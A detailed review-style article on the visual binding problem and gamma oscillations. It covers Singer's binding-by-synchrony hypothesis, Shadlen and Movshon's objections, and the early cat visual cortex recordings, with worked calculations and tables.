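# Gamma oscillations, the binding problem and consciousness: Singer's synchrony hypothesis and the Crick-Koch proposal

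## The binding problem and how brain rhythms are measured

Gamma oscillations are rhythms in the brain's electrical activity at about 30 to 80 cycles per second (hertz, or Hz). In the late 1980s, physiologists recording from the visual cortex of cats found that separate groups of neurons could fire together at about 40 Hz. Wolf Singer, a neurophysiologist in Frankfurt, and his colleagues proposed that this synchrony marks which features belong to the same object, a hypothesis now known as binding by synchrony. In 1990 Francis Crick, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, and the neuroscientist Christof Koch proposed that the synchrony also underlies visual awareness. *Binding and Consciousness* (Revonsuo and Newman, 1999) credits them with being the first to connect binding explicitly with a theory of consciousness. The two proposals are separate, because synchrony could bind features into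 objects without producing awareness, or underlie awareness without binding features.

Singer's synchrony hypothesis and the Crick-Koch proposal both grew out of the binding problem in vision, the puzzle of how the brain represents which features belong together when different neurons signal different features.

### A red square and a green circle

A simple visual system might have four groups of neurons that respond to red, green, squares and circles respectively, wherever these appear in view. A red square beside a green circle would make all four groups fire spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons use to signal. A green square beside a red circle would make the same four groups fire, so their activity would not show which colour belongs to which shape. This ambiguity would not arise with a single red square, but it grows quickly as objects are added. With five objects in five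 different colours and five different shapes, 120 possible pairings (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) would activate the same groups.

Frank Rosenblatt, a pioneer of artificial neural networks, published an example of this kind in 1961. The theorist Christoph von der Malsburg uses it in *Binding in Models of Perception and Brain Function* (1995) to show how errors arise at later stages of processing. Rosenblatt's system has one neuron for triangles, one for squares, one for anything in the upper half of the visual field and one for anything in the lower half. Suppose an output neuron detects "square in the upper half" by firing whenever the "square" and "upper" neurons are active together. It will also fire, wrongly, when a triangle appears above a square, because the triangle activates "upper" and the square activates "square". Von der Malsburg calls this the superposition catastrophe, in which the features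 of several objects fuse into one undifferentiated whole.

Position can help the brain work out which features belong together, but only where neurons still encode it. Each visual neuron has a receptive field, the part of the visual field in which a stimulus changes its firing, and at the early stages of the cortex these fields are small. If a "red" neuron and a "square" neuron with the same small receptive field both fire, the red and the square are probably in the same place. But recognising a square wherever it falls takes neurons that respond to it regardless of position. In most theories the brain gets them by generalising over position separately for each feature, and von der Malsburg points out that this discards the information that would have shown which features belong together.

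### When people misbind

People sometimes see the features of one object on another. In *Illusory Conjunctions in the Perception of Objects* (1982, reprinted 2012), Anne Treisman and Hilary Schmidt studied these errors, such as seeing a green rose with grey leaves in a red vase. They expected such "illusory conjunctions" when a brief exposure or a competing task stops people from attending to objects one at a time. *The eye that binds* (Reuther, Chakravarthi and Hunt, 2019) summarises why we would seldom notice them in daily life. Nothing would alert us to a misplaced colour unless we attended to the object, and attending would correct the error.

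Prinzmetal (1981), in *Principles of feature integration in visual perception*, describes one of Treisman and Schmidt's experiments. Participants briefly saw three coloured letters in a row between two black digits. They reported the digits first, then whether a target such as a red N had been present. Some displays without the target contained its colour and its shape on different letters (a green N, a red X, a blue S), and others contained only one of the two (a green N, a brown X, a blue S). Misperception, such as taking green for red, should produce false reports of a red N about equally often in both. Participants falsely reported the target on 35 per cent of the displays with both features and on 22 per cent of those with only one. The 13-point difference is the evidence for misbinding, and the remaining false reports are due to ordinary misperception and guessing.

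It is less certain than it once seemed how much such errors reveal about binding. In another experiment Treisman and Schmidt found that illusory conjunctions disappeared when participants no longer had to report digits, which fitted their theory that attention binds features. Henderson and McClelland (2020), in *Intrusions into the shadow of attention*, review the objections that removing the digits also reduced the load on memory and that participants in that version knew in advance where the target would appear. They also argue that most of the illusory conjunctions in the literature occurred between closely spaced items and may come from crowding, the interference of neighbouring items with each other's perception. But colours also sometimes migrate from the opposite half of the visual field, which crowding cannot explain. These errors might be slips of memory made while the participant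 is naming digits. When participants named the letter before the digits, the effect vanished in one of Henderson and McClelland's experiments but only weakened in another, in which participants learned the order of report after the display had gone. Memory therefore probably explains some of the effect but not all of it.

People can combine colour and motion wrongly even when they are not rushed or doing a second task. In a display by Wu, Kanai and Shimojo, red dots in the central region drift one way and green dots the other, while the outer region has the opposite pairing. People who look at the centre can see the outer dots move with the central pairing. Arnold (2026), in *Suggestions that there is no visual binding problem ignore evidence*, uses this illusion against the view of Scholte and de Haan (2025) that the whole problem is an artefact of theory. In *Beyond binding*, they point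 out that visual neurons usually respond to several features at once, and that colour, shape and motion occur together in predictable ways in natural scenes. Arnold's reply is hard to answer, because it is unclear how the visual system could combine colour and motion wrongly if it never had to combine them.

The disagreement is narrower than the titles suggest. In a later letter, also called *Beyond binding*, Scholte and de Haan (2026) accept that explicit binding is necessary when natural regularities don't determine which features belong together, or when a task is directly about the relation between features. The red square and the green circle are an example of the first case, because no natural regularity links squares with red.

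### Three problems under one name

In vision, binding includes both joining the colour and shape found at one place and grouping parts across space. Roelfsema (2023), in *Solving the binding problem*, gives the example of two unfamiliar shapes drawn on top of each other. A viewer can tell that two separated pieces of outline belong to one shape and a third piece to the other. The viewer uses cues that Gestalt psychologists described in the early twentieth century, including alignment, connectedness and similarity of colour or texture.

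Feature joining and spatial grouping are different tasks, but they interact. Prinzmetal had twelve people look for a plus sign in two lines of circles. On some trials there was no plus, only a vertical bar in one circle and a horizontal bar in another. Participants reported an illusory plus on 22 per cent of trials when the two bars lay in the same line of circles and on 15 per cent when they lay in different lines, although the bars were equally far apart in both cases.

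Experience also feels unified, in that a square and a circle appear together in one visual world. Revonsuo and Newman note that the usual formulations of the binding problem in visual neuroscience do not mention consciousness. A full account of how neurons pair colours with shapes would still not explain why the result is an experience, or why it is a single experience.

The difference between these problems affects what a given recording can prove. *Finding synchrony in the desynchronized EEG* (Ahmed and Cash, 2013) describes how the early cat experiments recorded from neurons with separate receptive fields and often nearly identical preferences for edge orientation. Synchrony was strongest when one continuous bar of light crossed both fields. These experiments tested grouping across space, so they don't directly address how the brain binds a color to a shape, such as red to a square.

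### Why not one neuron for every combination?

A dedicated "red square" neuron would remove the ambiguity, and the brain does contain neurons of this kind. Some cells in the visual cortex respond only to a combination such as red vertical lines, and some cells at higher stages respond to whole categories such as zebras. According to Singer, neurons tuned to features that often occur together converge on one target cell, whose threshold is high enough that it responds mainly to the combination.

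Dedicating a cell to each combination of features would require too many cells. If an object can vary in six properties with ten distinguishable values each, there are a million combinations. With ten properties there are ten billion, without counting the ways the object can be arranged relative to its neighbours. Roelfsema writes that the possible conjunctions outnumber the neurons of the visual brain. Shadlen and Movshon (1999), who criticize binding by synchrony, accept this part of the argument and call theories built on such "cardinal" cells implausible.

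Novelty is a second obstacle. People can see at once which stripes belong to a zebra in a pose they have never seen before, even though they are very unlikely to already have a neuron for that exact arrangement. Von der Malsburg argues that neurons cannot code every combination, although each codes some combination. Roelfsema accordingly distinguishes "base groupings", which the wiring supplies quickly for familiar conjunctions, from "incremental grouping", a slower and flexible process that tags the features of one object and sets them apart from the rest. Binding by synchrony is one hypothesis about how the features are tagged. Its main rival, binding by rate enhancement, holds that neurons coding the features of one object all raise their firing rate.

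### Recording spikes and rhythms

Testing either idea requires knowing when neurons fire, and some methods measure this much more directly than others. A fine electrode beside a neuron records that neuron's spikes, or the mixed spikes of a few neighbours (multi-unit activity). It also records slower voltage changes, called the local field potential. These come mostly from the summed currents at nearby synapses, the contacts through which neurons excite or inhibit one another.

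Intracranial EEG (electroencephalography) uses electrodes placed on or in the brain. In humans this is nearly always done for medical reasons, usually to locate the source of epileptic seizures. Ordinary EEG uses electrodes on the scalp, where the signal is typically about a tenth the size of the local field potential because it has to pass through tissue and bone. MEG (magnetoencephalography) uses sensors outside the head to detect the weak magnetic fields that the brain's currents produce.

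All the summed signals are especially sensitive to activity that rises and falls in step. If 10,000 equal currents fluctuate independently, their sum fluctuates only about 100 times as much as one of them (the square root of 10,000). If they fluctuate together, the sum fluctuates 10,000 times as much. A gamma rhythm in the EEG is therefore good evidence that many synapses somewhere are active in step. However, binding by synchrony is a claim about which neurons are involved and which object they respond to, and the EEG rhythm does not identify either.

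The standard tool for pairs of neurons is the cross-correlogram, which plots how often neuron B fires at each delay before or after a spike of neuron A. If the two fire independently, the plot is flat. If they tend to fire together, it has a peak near zero. If they share a 40 Hz rhythm, it has further peaks about 25 milliseconds to either side, because one cycle lasts 25 milliseconds.

Experimenters have to allow for coincidences that happen by chance. Suppose A fires 20 times a second and B 30 times a second for 100 seconds. A then produces 2,000 spikes, and the probability that B fires within any given 2-millisecond window is about 0.06, so about 120 coincidences are expected by chance. Synchrony is the excess over that number. A stimulus that drives both neurons at the same moments also creates coincidences, which experimenters estimate by pairing A's spikes from one trial with B's from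 another. The width of the peak matters too. Roelfsema takes a peak about 100 milliseconds wide as a sign of a rhythm slower than gamma, because four 40 Hz cycles would fit inside it.

For continuous signals such as field potentials or EEG, researchers more often measure phase synchrony. The phase of an oscillation is its position within the cycle, written as an angle. Two signals are phase-synchronous when the difference between their angles stays steady over time or from trial to trial. One common measure treats each observed difference as an arrow of length one pointing in that direction, and averages the arrows:

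R = |(1/N) Σ exp(i(φ₁ − φ₂))|

Here φ₁ and φ₂ are the two phases and N is the number of observations. R is 1 if the phase difference never changes and close to 0 if it is random. A steady lag also gives R = 1, so two sites can be phase-synchronous at 40 Hz while one always trails the other by 5 milliseconds, a fifth of a cycle. When the sensors are outside the head, one source in the brain reaches many of them at once and can make two look synchronised when only one piece of cortex is active.

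### Where the rhythm comes from, and what resembles it

Gamma oscillations don't need an external source of timing. In the best-known circuit model, excitatory neurons (pyramidal cells) excite fast-spiking inhibitory neurons, which then silence the pyramidal cells for some milliseconds. As the inhibition wears off, the pyramidal cells fire again nearly together, because they were all released at once, and the cycle repeats. In a rival model, the inhibitory neurons set the rhythm by inhibiting one another, and the pyramidal cells merely fire in the gaps. Ahmed and Cash considered it an open question which model is right. In both models the rhythm results from ordinary local wiring, so its presence alone is not evidence that the brain uses it for anything.

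High-gamma activity usually differs from a gamma oscillation, despite the similar name. A power spectrum shows how strong a signal is at each frequency, and in most brain recordings it slopes downward as frequency rises. A gamma oscillation adds a bump to this slope, somewhere between about 30 and 80 Hz. Han, Shapley and Xing (2021), in *Gamma rhythms in the visual cortex*, reserve the term "gamma rhythm" for this bump and distinguish it from a rise in power across a wide range of frequencies, which behaves much like the spiking of the local neurons. High-gamma activity, above about 70 Hz, is usually a broad rise of this kind. A spike is abrupt, so it has energy at many frequencies, as a handclap does, and more spikes can raise power over the whole range without any rhythm.

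A study that averages power from, say, 30 to 100 Hz and reports an increase in "gamma" may have found either a narrow peak or a broad rise in power. A narrow peak means that neurons are firing rhythmically and partly in step, as binding by synchrony would need if gamma provides the timing. A broad rise mostly means that neurons are firing more, as binding by rate enhancement predicts.

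## The synchrony hypothesis and the objections in principle

The idea that timing could bind features predates the recordings that made it well known. In 1974 the psychologist Peter Milner suggested that neighbouring cells might synchronise one another's firing when a figure excites them, and that this synchrony could be "the unifying characteristic that ties the elements of a figure together" (quoted in Besosa, Qin and colleagues, *Spectral dependence as a framework for neural coordination*, 2026). He also suggested that spikes that reach a cell together add up better than scattered ones, so signals from different objects could take different paths through the visual system and interfere less with each other.

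Seven years later, von der Malsburg (1981) turned the idea into a general theory in *The Correlation Theory of Brain Function*. He argued that conventional brain theory could not express a relation between two active cells, such as both representing parts of the same object. In his theory, correlations in the fine timing of the cells' signals express this relation. These correlations also switch synapses rapidly between a conducting and a non-conducting state, which temporarily rewires the network. He called this process synaptic modulation. Von der Malsburg and Schneider (1986) applied the theory to hearing, in a model that separates sounds. In the model, neurons for the parts of a sound spectrum that grow louder and softer together fire in synchrony, and they lose synchrony with the neurons for other sounds.

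Singer came to the idea from physiology. He and von der Malsburg wrote a chapter together in 1988 on how the brain organises its own wiring, and in 1989 his group reported synchronous firing in cat visual cortex. Singer's version applies the theory to the grouping of visual features, with gamma oscillations providing the timing. It doesn't need synapses that switch on and off, because a change in the relative timing of two groups of neurons alone can change how strongly one affects the other.

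### What the hypothesis claims

Binding by synchrony combines four claims:

1. A neuron's firing rate indicates how well the stimulus matches the feature that the neuron codes.
2. The timing of its spikes indicates which object the feature belongs to. Neurons coding features of one object fire within a few milliseconds of each other, and neurons coding different objects do not.
3. Neurons that receive these spikes can read the timing, because they respond more strongly to spikes that arrive together.
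4. The grouping can change within a fraction of a second, so that a neuron fires in step with one group now and with another group shortly afterwards.

Some of these claims could be true even if others are false. For example, neurons might fire in synchrony whenever they respond to the same object, without any other neuron using that synchrony. The synchrony would then be an effect of grouping and would not bind anything.

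The case for using timing starts from the limits of firing rate. The encyclopedia article *Oscillations, Synchrony, and Neuronal Codes* points out that a neuron's rate already depends on how intense the stimulus is and how well it fits the neuron's preferences. If the "red" neuron and the "circle" neuron both fire strongly, the scene may contain a red circle, or a vivid red square and a very clear green circle. Binding by rate enhancement has to keep the two objects apart in some other way, such as by processing them in turn. Roelfsema ties this kind of binding to attention spreading through the representation of one object.

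The other argument for synchrony is speed. Two synchronous spikes can signal a relation within milliseconds, whereas Singer estimates in a later chapter, *Cortical Dynamics*, that it might take several hundred milliseconds to tell the more active neurons from the less active ones. Suppose one neuron fires 20 times a second and another 30 times. In 100 milliseconds they produce two and three spikes on average, and if the spikes come at random, the standard deviations are 1.4 and 1.7. Even after half a second, the averages are only 10 and 15, with standard deviations of 3.2 and 3.9.

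Averaging over many neurons would speed up a rate code. A hundred neurons of each kind would produce totals of about 200 and 300 spikes in 100 milliseconds, and the difference would be obvious if their random variations were independent. Singer concedes that averaging could work in principle but considers it a poor solution, because cortical neurons fire sparsely and share some of their random variation. His speed argument is strong against a code that relies on single neurons but much weaker against one that uses large populations.

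### Two objects in one 25-millisecond cycle

The red square and green circle need only four neurons and one rhythm. Suppose each neuron fires once in every 25-millisecond cycle of a 40 Hz rhythm, and the neurons for one object fire half a cycle after the neurons for the other. The spikes then come at these times, in milliseconds:

| Neuron | Red square, green circle | Green square, red circle |
|---|---|---|
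| Red | 0, 25, 50 | 0, 25, 50 |
| Green | 12.5, 37.5, 62.5 | 12.5, 37.5, 62.5 |
| Square | 0, 25, 50 | 12.5, 37.5, 62.5 |
| Circle | 12.5, 37.5, 62.5 | 0, 25, 50 |

Every neuron fires 40 times a second in both scenes, so only the timing of the spikes distinguishes the scenes. A fifth neuron that receives input from "red" and "square", and fires only when both inputs arrive within 5 milliseconds of each other, will respond in every cycle of the first scene and never in the second. If the objects swap colours, "square" has to shift its firing by half a cycle, which could in principle take only a cycle or two.

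Real neurons fire less regularly than those in the table. A population can oscillate steadily while each neuron in it skips many cycles, and Singer notes that a single neuron's spikes may then look random. The "red" neuron in the table is best thought of as a group of neurons, with a different few firing in each cycle.

### How many objects fit into a cycle

One cycle has room for only a few separate labels, because two groups must fire far enough apart for a receiving neuron to distinguish them. If synchrony is precise to 5 milliseconds, a 25-millisecond cycle holds five labels. If it is precise to 10 milliseconds, the cycle holds only two. The five coloured shapes, with their 120 possible pairings, would therefore just fit at 5 milliseconds but not at 10.

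The number of labels also depends on the frequency. A 30 Hz cycle lasts 33 milliseconds and has room for three to six labels at the same precisions, while an 80 Hz cycle lasts 12.5 milliseconds and has room for one or two. Von der Malsburg's original proposal required tighter synchrony, within about 3 milliseconds, which would allow eight labels at 40 Hz. But Shadlen and Movshon point out that experimenters more often report synchrony within 10 to 20 milliseconds. At 20 milliseconds, a 40 Hz cycle has room for only one label, so the scheme cannot separate two objects.

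Shadlen and Movshon call the gain in information meagre. It is small in bits, since a choice among five labels carries only about 2.3 bits (log₂ 5) and a choice between two carries one. But firing rates already indicate which features are present, so the labels only have to distinguish the objects that the brain is grouping at that moment. Two labels are enough for the red square and the green circle. The low capacity is a serious problem only if the brain binds many objects at once.

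Some active mechanism must also keep the groups apart. If two groups oscillated at 40 Hz with unrelated timing, each cycle would last 25 milliseconds, and the chance of one group firing within 5 milliseconds before or after the other would be 10 / 25, or 40 per cent. Two objects would then often fuse by accident. Von der Malsburg and Schneider's model avoids this by desynchronising neurons that respond to different sounds, as well as synchronising those that respond to the same sound.

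### How does the brain find the right grouping?

In 1999 the physiologists Michael Shadlen and Anthony Movshon argued against the hypothesis in a review, *Synchrony Unbound*. Singer's *Neuronal synchrony* (1999) and Gray's *The temporal correlation hypothesis of visual feature integration* (1999) defended it in the same volume of the journal *Neuron*. Much of Shadlen and Movshon's review concerns experiments, but some of its objections would apply whatever the recordings showed.

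One objection is that the hypothesis describes how the brain signals a grouping but not how it arrives at one. Their example is a pile of four overlapping arrows, in which two pieces of outline lie on one straight line and have the same colour but belong to different arrows. A neuron in V1, the first stage of visual cortex in primates, has a small receptive field, so it has access only to local cues like these, which would lead to the wrong grouping. People see the arrows correctly because they consider which arrow is in front, and perhaps what they know about objects.

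Shadlen and Movshon conclude that the brain must complete the computation at a higher stage. The effects of brain injuries also suggest this. People with Balint's syndrome, which follows damage on both sides of the brain where the occipital and parietal lobes meet, see only parts of a scene at a time. Damage to earlier visual areas causes many deficits, but none that obviously concern binding. If higher areas complete the computation, it is also unclear why neurons in V1 should represent the result again. One possible reason is that a high-level neuron for arrows does not specify the contours of a particular arrow, so feedback might have to mark them in V1. But the known feedback connections seem much too coarse to select the right neurons without their neighbours.

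Singer replies that the network does the grouping as it synchronises. Neurons in the visual cortex have many connections with others at the same stage of processing, and experience strengthens those between neurons whose features often occur together in natural scenes. Like pendulum clocks on a shared beam, rhythmically active groups of neurons synchronise more easily the more strongly they are connected. Neurons that respond to aligned or similar contours are therefore likely to synchronise without signals from higher stages. On this account, the strengths of the connections encode the Gestalt rules of grouping.

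This answer works for familiar regularities. It does not help with the arrows, where alignment and shared colour are misleading cues. It also does not cover the red square, because experience gives the brain no reason to connect "red" more strongly to "square" than to "circle". The neurons for "red" and "square" would have to get their shared timing from earlier neurons that respond to the same place, and that timing would have to persist through several stages of processing. Singer cites recordings in which neurons in higher visual areas signal the timing of stimuli to within milliseconds, which suggests that it could.

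Von der Malsburg and Schneider's model allows for top-down influence, since how strongly its neurons are coupled depends both on similarities in the input and on whether the neurons belong to a stored pattern. But they work out only the first factor in their 1986 paper. Shadlen and Movshon are therefore right that synchrony is at most part of a theory of binding. This is not an objection to synchrony as the binding signal, because a rate code would need the same computation to determine which features belong together.

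### Reading the timing without a dedicated neuron

The fifth neuron in the worked example, which fires when "red" and "square" coincide, is a "red square" neuron. Shadlen and Movshon object that the hypothesis was proposed because the brain would need implausibly many cells of this kind. If the brain needs one coincidence detector for every combination, synchrony does not reduce the number of cells it needs.

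They also consider the alternative that synchrony affects whole populations of receiving neurons rather than a single detector. These neurons would fire faster in response to synchronous input, but a higher firing rate does not show which of them belong together. The label would therefore be lost after one step, and the binding problem would return at the next stage.

Singer accepts that the objection would probably hold if each stream of processing ended in single cells that stood for whole objects, but he denies that the brain works this way. As far as anyone can tell, information stays spread over many neurons all the way from the senses to the muscles. A synchronous group at one stage can set off a corresponding synchronous group at the next, so the label passes on as timing and never has to become the firing rate of one cell. In *Neuronal assemblies*, Singer, Engel and colleagues also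 include dedicated neurons, proposing that individually tuned neurons represent elementary relations and flexible groups represent the complex ones that would take too many dedicated cells.

Passing the label along does not explain how it affects behaviour. Someone who has to press a key for a red square must at some point respond to that combination and not to a red circle. Singer describes a mechanism that might produce this selective response without a cell dedicated to the combination. The excitability of neurons in an oscillating group rises and falls over each cycle, so spikes that arrive when it is high have a large effect, and spikes that arrive half a cycle later have very little.

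Suppose, then, that a group of neurons that receives signals from shape neurons oscillates in step with "red". In the first scene of the worked example, only spikes from "square" would get through, and in the second, only spikes from "circle". The same group could identify the green object's shape by shifting into step with "green". With ten colours and ten shapes, the group would need connections from ten kinds of shape neuron and a way of following any of ten colours, whereas dedicated cells would have to cover 100 combinations. This resembles Milner's suggestion that synchrony could send the signals from different objects along different paths.

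So the objection is not fatal, but answering it requires some other process to decide which colour the reader should follow. A reader of this kind also deals with only one object at a time, so the scheme would lose part of the advantage that Singer claims for synchrony over binding by rate enhancement, namely that several objects can keep their labels at once.

### Coincidences by chance

Synchronous spikes can mark a group only if they are rare otherwise. Shadlen and Movshon begin with a neuron for which they are. It has ten inputs, each firing at random 10 times a second, so 100 spikes arrive per second. After any one of them, the neuron can expect 100 × 0.005 = 0.5 more within 5 milliseconds. If the inputs are independent, the chance that at least three more arrive in that time is

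P = 1 − e^(−m)(1 + m + m²/2)

where m is the expected number. With m = 0.5 this gives about 0.014. A neuron that fires only when four spikes arrive within 5 milliseconds would therefore fire by chance only about once a second (100 × 0.014 = 1.4), and a spike from it would usually mean that something had brought its inputs together.

Cortical neurons have far more inputs than this. According to Shadlen and Movshon, each receives 3,000 to 10,000 synapses, of which 85 per cent are excitatory, and about 1,000 nearby neurons excite it directly. They estimate that a neuron receives several hundred excitatory spikes for every spike it fires. The calculation below keeps their other assumptions: each active input fires independently 10 times a second, every spike counts equally and the window is 5 milliseconds.

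| Active inputs | Spikes arriving per second | Expected in 5 ms | Chance of at least three more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.014 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 5 | 0.875 |
| 300 | 3,000 | 15 | 0.99996 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 50 | practically 1 |

With a few hundred active inputs, almost every spike arrives together with several others. Even in a window of 1 millisecond, a spike arriving at a neuron with 1,000 inputs is expected to coincide with ten others, and the probability that it coincides with at least three is 0.997. Shadlen and Movshon accept that synchrony within a millisecond could stand out to a neuron that receives less input, but they doubt that cortical neurons can detect it.

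However, four coincident spikes is a low threshold for a neuron with 1,000 inputs, and a higher threshold changes the result. Such a neuron receives an average of 50 spikes in 5 milliseconds, with a typical variation of about seven (the square root of 50). If 30 of the inputs fire 40 times a second at unrelated times, they contribute about six of those spikes, and the expected total rises to 54 or 55, well within the normal variation. If all 30 fire together, the total in that window is about 78. That is 28 above the average, or four times the typical variation, and chance alone would very rarely produce a total that high.

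Chance coincidences therefore hide synchrony among a handful of inputs but not among a few dozen. The neuron's response still would not show which 30 of its 1,000 inputs had fired together. Shadlen and Movshon make a similar point about the small example, in which any of 210 sets of four inputs could have caused the response. They suggest that combining the responses of several receiving neurons with overlapping inputs could narrow down which set it was.

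The assumed firing rates matter just as much. In *Neural synchrony in cortical networks*, Gansel (2022) reviews estimates that the brain's energy supply can support an average of about five spikes per neuron per second in the rat cortex and less than one in the human cortex. An arriving spike also fails to produce a response at the synapse between 50 and 90 per cent of the time. If 1,000 inputs each fire once a second through synapses that fail 90 per cent of the time, only 100 effective spikes arrive per second, and the chance of three more within 5 milliseconds falls back to 0.014. But these firing rates are averages over the whole cortex, and Shadlen and Movshon are concerned with patches of cortex that are responding to a stimulus, where rates are higher. A 90 per cent failure rate would also leave only about three of the 30 spikes in a synchronous volley.

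Shadlen and Movshon anticipate the appeal to sparse firing. They answer that a neuron with few effective inputs would not need to select among them, and there would be no binding problem. This is unconvincing because Rosenblatt's "square in the upper half" neuron has only two inputs and still responds wrongly when a triangle appears above a square.

Gansel adds evidence that neurons are well suited to detecting near-coincidences. The fastest excitatory receptors can close in less than a millisecond, and inhibition that closely follows excitation may leave a neuron only a few milliseconds to add up its inputs. A neuron also fires at a lower threshold when its voltage rises quickly, as it does when many spikes arrive at once. Aertsen (1993) treats synchrony as a code directly available to the brain, because converging neurons affect their target much more strongly when they fire nearly together.

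Gansel also disputes the assumption that inputs are independent. An influential model by Shadlen and William Newsome makes this assumption and predicts that a neuron's voltage will fluctuate only slightly around its average. Recordings from living animals have instead shown quiet periods broken by large, brief jumps, as if inputs often arrived in coordinated volleys. These recordings weaken the calculation of chance coincidences, but they don't show that synchrony can work as a label for objects. If volleys are common for other reasons, a neuron receives even more synchronous input that could be mistaken for the kind that signals binding.

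The stimulus can produce such volleys. Shadlen and Movshon note that a sudden visual event makes cortical neurons start firing with a precision of a few milliseconds, which is at least as precise as the synchrony reported in the cat experiments. An experimenter can distinguish synchrony caused by the stimulus from the kind Singer proposes by comparing repeated trials, but a neuron receiving the spikes cannot. Singer's general view of timing partly answers this objection, because simultaneous events usually do have a common cause, so treating them as related would often be correct.

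Eye movements are a harder case. According to Singer, primates shift their gaze about four times a second, and each shift brings every object in view onto new neurons at nearly the same moment. The neurons responding to the red square and the green circle would then start firing together, even though they represent different objects. At 40 Hz there are only about ten cycles before the next eye movement, and the two groups would have to fall out of synchrony early enough in that time for other neurons to detect the difference.

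## Recordings from cat visual cortex

Physiologists knew of fast brain rhythms for half a century before anyone connected them with binding. In 1938 Herbert Jasper and Howard Andrews noticed brain waves of 35 to 45 cycles per second and suggested the name "gamma waves", but according to Ahmed and Cash, the waves appeared too irregularly to analyse. In the 1940s Edgar Adrian recorded fast, regular waves in the olfactory system of hedgehogs, and Walter Freeman and his colleagues later showed that cells in the olfactory system fire at gamma frequencies in response to odours. In 1981 Bouyer and colleagues described similar rhythms in the frontal and parietal cortex of cats that sat motionless and watched for a mouse. These studies linked fast rhythms to sensing and attention, but none compared the brain's response to one object with its response to two.

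### A rhythm near 40 Hz

Two German groups began studying gamma oscillations in cat visual cortex at almost the same time, one led by Reinhard Eckhorn in Marburg and the other by Singer in Frankfurt. Charles Gray, who made the Frankfurt recordings, had earlier worked on the olfactory bulb of rabbits.

Most of the early recordings came from anaesthetised cats. Gray and Viana Di Prisco (1997), in *Stimulus-Dependent Neuronal Oscillations and Local Synchronization in Striate Cortex*, describe a typical preparation. The cat breathes an anaesthetic gas through a ventilator. A second drug paralyses its muscles, including those that move the eyes, because eye movements would change which neurons a stimulus excites. Contact lenses focus its eyes on a screen 57 centimetres away. The experimenter lowers an electrode into the cortex, finds the receptive field of the neurons at its tip, and moves a bar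 of light across that field.

Eckhorn and his colleagues (1988) recorded from areas 17 and 18 with arrays of 7 or 19 electrodes spaced a quarter to a third of a millimetre apart. Suitable stimuli set off rhythms of 35 to 85 Hz in the spikes and the local field potential. Rhythms at separate sites were coherent, meaning that their relative timing stayed steady, when the neurons there shared at least one preference, such as orientation or direction of movement. This held within one column of cortex, between neighbouring patches and between the two areas. Eckhorn's group proposed that the rhythms link related features of a scene.

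In 1989 Gray and Singer reported in *Stimulus-specific neuronal oscillations in orientation columns of cat visual cortex* that neurons in the same two areas respond to a well-aligned moving bar with a rhythm that peaks near 40 Hz. The spikes were synchronised with the local field potential from the same electrode, so the rhythm came from a local population rather than a single cell. Most neurons in these areas prefer edges of a particular orientation, and neighbours tend to share that preference. The field potential oscillated most strongly when the bar had the orientation and direction that the local neurons preferred.

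Gray and Singer also recorded from the lateral geniculate nucleus, the part of the thalamus that relays signals from the eyes to the cortex, and found no rhythm between 20 and 70 Hz. They concluded that the cortex generates the rhythm. This matters for binding because a rhythm that came from the eye could synchronize two cortical sites even if the cortex did no grouping.

In 1992 Ghose and Freeman reported that many thalamic neurons fire rhythmically, often without a visual stimulus, at frequencies that overlap with those in the cortex. They suggested that the cortex merely passes on a mixture of independent thalamic rhythms. Gray and Viana Di Prisco replied that the cortical rhythm mostly disappears without a visual stimulus, which does not fit a constant thalamic source. They added that in later recordings the thalamic rhythm was near 80 Hz, about twice the cortical frequency.

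Castelo-Branco and colleagues then recorded from the retina, thalamus and cortex in the same anaesthetised cats. *Synaptic Plasticity Controls Sensory Responses through Frequency-Dependent Gamma Oscillation Resonance* summarises their result as two rhythms that can coexist in the cortex. The faster one, at 60 to 120 Hz, follows the retina and thalamus, and the slower one, at 30 to 60 Hz, arises in the cortex. More recent work supports a cortical origin for the slower rhythm. *Cortical gamma-band resonance preferentially transmits coherent input* (2021) describes an experiment in which pyramidal neurons in cat visual cortex were made sensitive to light. Under a constant beam, they fired in a gamma rhythm much like the one that visual stimuli produce. Gray and Singer were therefore right that the rhythm near 40 Hz arises in the cortex, although the thalamus oscillates more than they thought.

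### One bar or two

A rhythm within one patch of cortex does not bind anything, so the crucial experiment was the one later in 1989 in which Gray, Singer, Peter König and Andreas Engel recorded from two patches at once. According to Ahmed and Cash, the sites were 2 to 7 millimetres apart, yet the two groups of neurons often fired in step with almost no lag, especially when they responded best to the same orientation.

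The experimenters then kept the electrodes in place and changed only the stimulus. At sites about 7 millimetres apart, they compared three displays:

| Display | Same direction of movement? | Light between the two fields? | Synchrony |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long bar across both fields | Yes | Yes | Strongest |
| Two short bars moving together | Yes | No | Weaker |
| Two short bars moving in opposite directions | No | No | Weakest or absent |

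Synchrony was strongest when the neurons responded to one object and weakest when they responded to two unrelated ones, as binding by synchrony predicts. If synchrony depended only on fixed connections between the two sites, it should have been the same in all three cases. Shadlen and Movshon, who examine this result closely, think it may be the one that made the hypothesis famous.

Their simplest complaint is that the 1989 paper shows the comparison in only two cases, out of a far larger number of recordings. Engel and Margaret Livingstone each later published more examples of synchrony between sites with matching orientations, but did not state whether a single bar covered both receptive fields in any of them. Singer's group partly addressed this in 1995 by repeating the comparison with single neurons whose receptive fields were aligned but did not overlap. Pairs synchronized when one long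 bar crossed both fields, but synchronized weakly or not at all when a separate bar crossed each field.

The repetition did not remove the second difficulty, which is that a long bar also excites the neurons between the two electrodes. Daniel Ts'o and colleagues had shown in 1986 that correlated firing weakens with distance. But a continuous bar activates a whole strip of cortex, so each patch can synchronise with its neighbours, and the two ends can synchronise through a chain of short links. A defender of the hypothesis could answer that this is how the cortex groups a continuous contour. In that case, the synchrony should also appear when the neurons in the middle are responding to another object, which the three displays do not test.

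The comparison between the two short-bar displays avoids the problem, since neither display has light in the gap, but it has a different weakness. Shadlen and Movshon point out that reversing one bar can make the response at that site less rhythmic and change its time course, and they see such differences in the published recordings. Gray and Singer's results make this plausible, because the rhythm is strongest for the preferred direction of movement. If both sites prefer the same direction, one of them gets a poor stimulus whenever the bars move in opposite directions, and a site that barely oscillates cannot synchronise its oscillation with another. Each step down the table can therefore be explained without involving objects.

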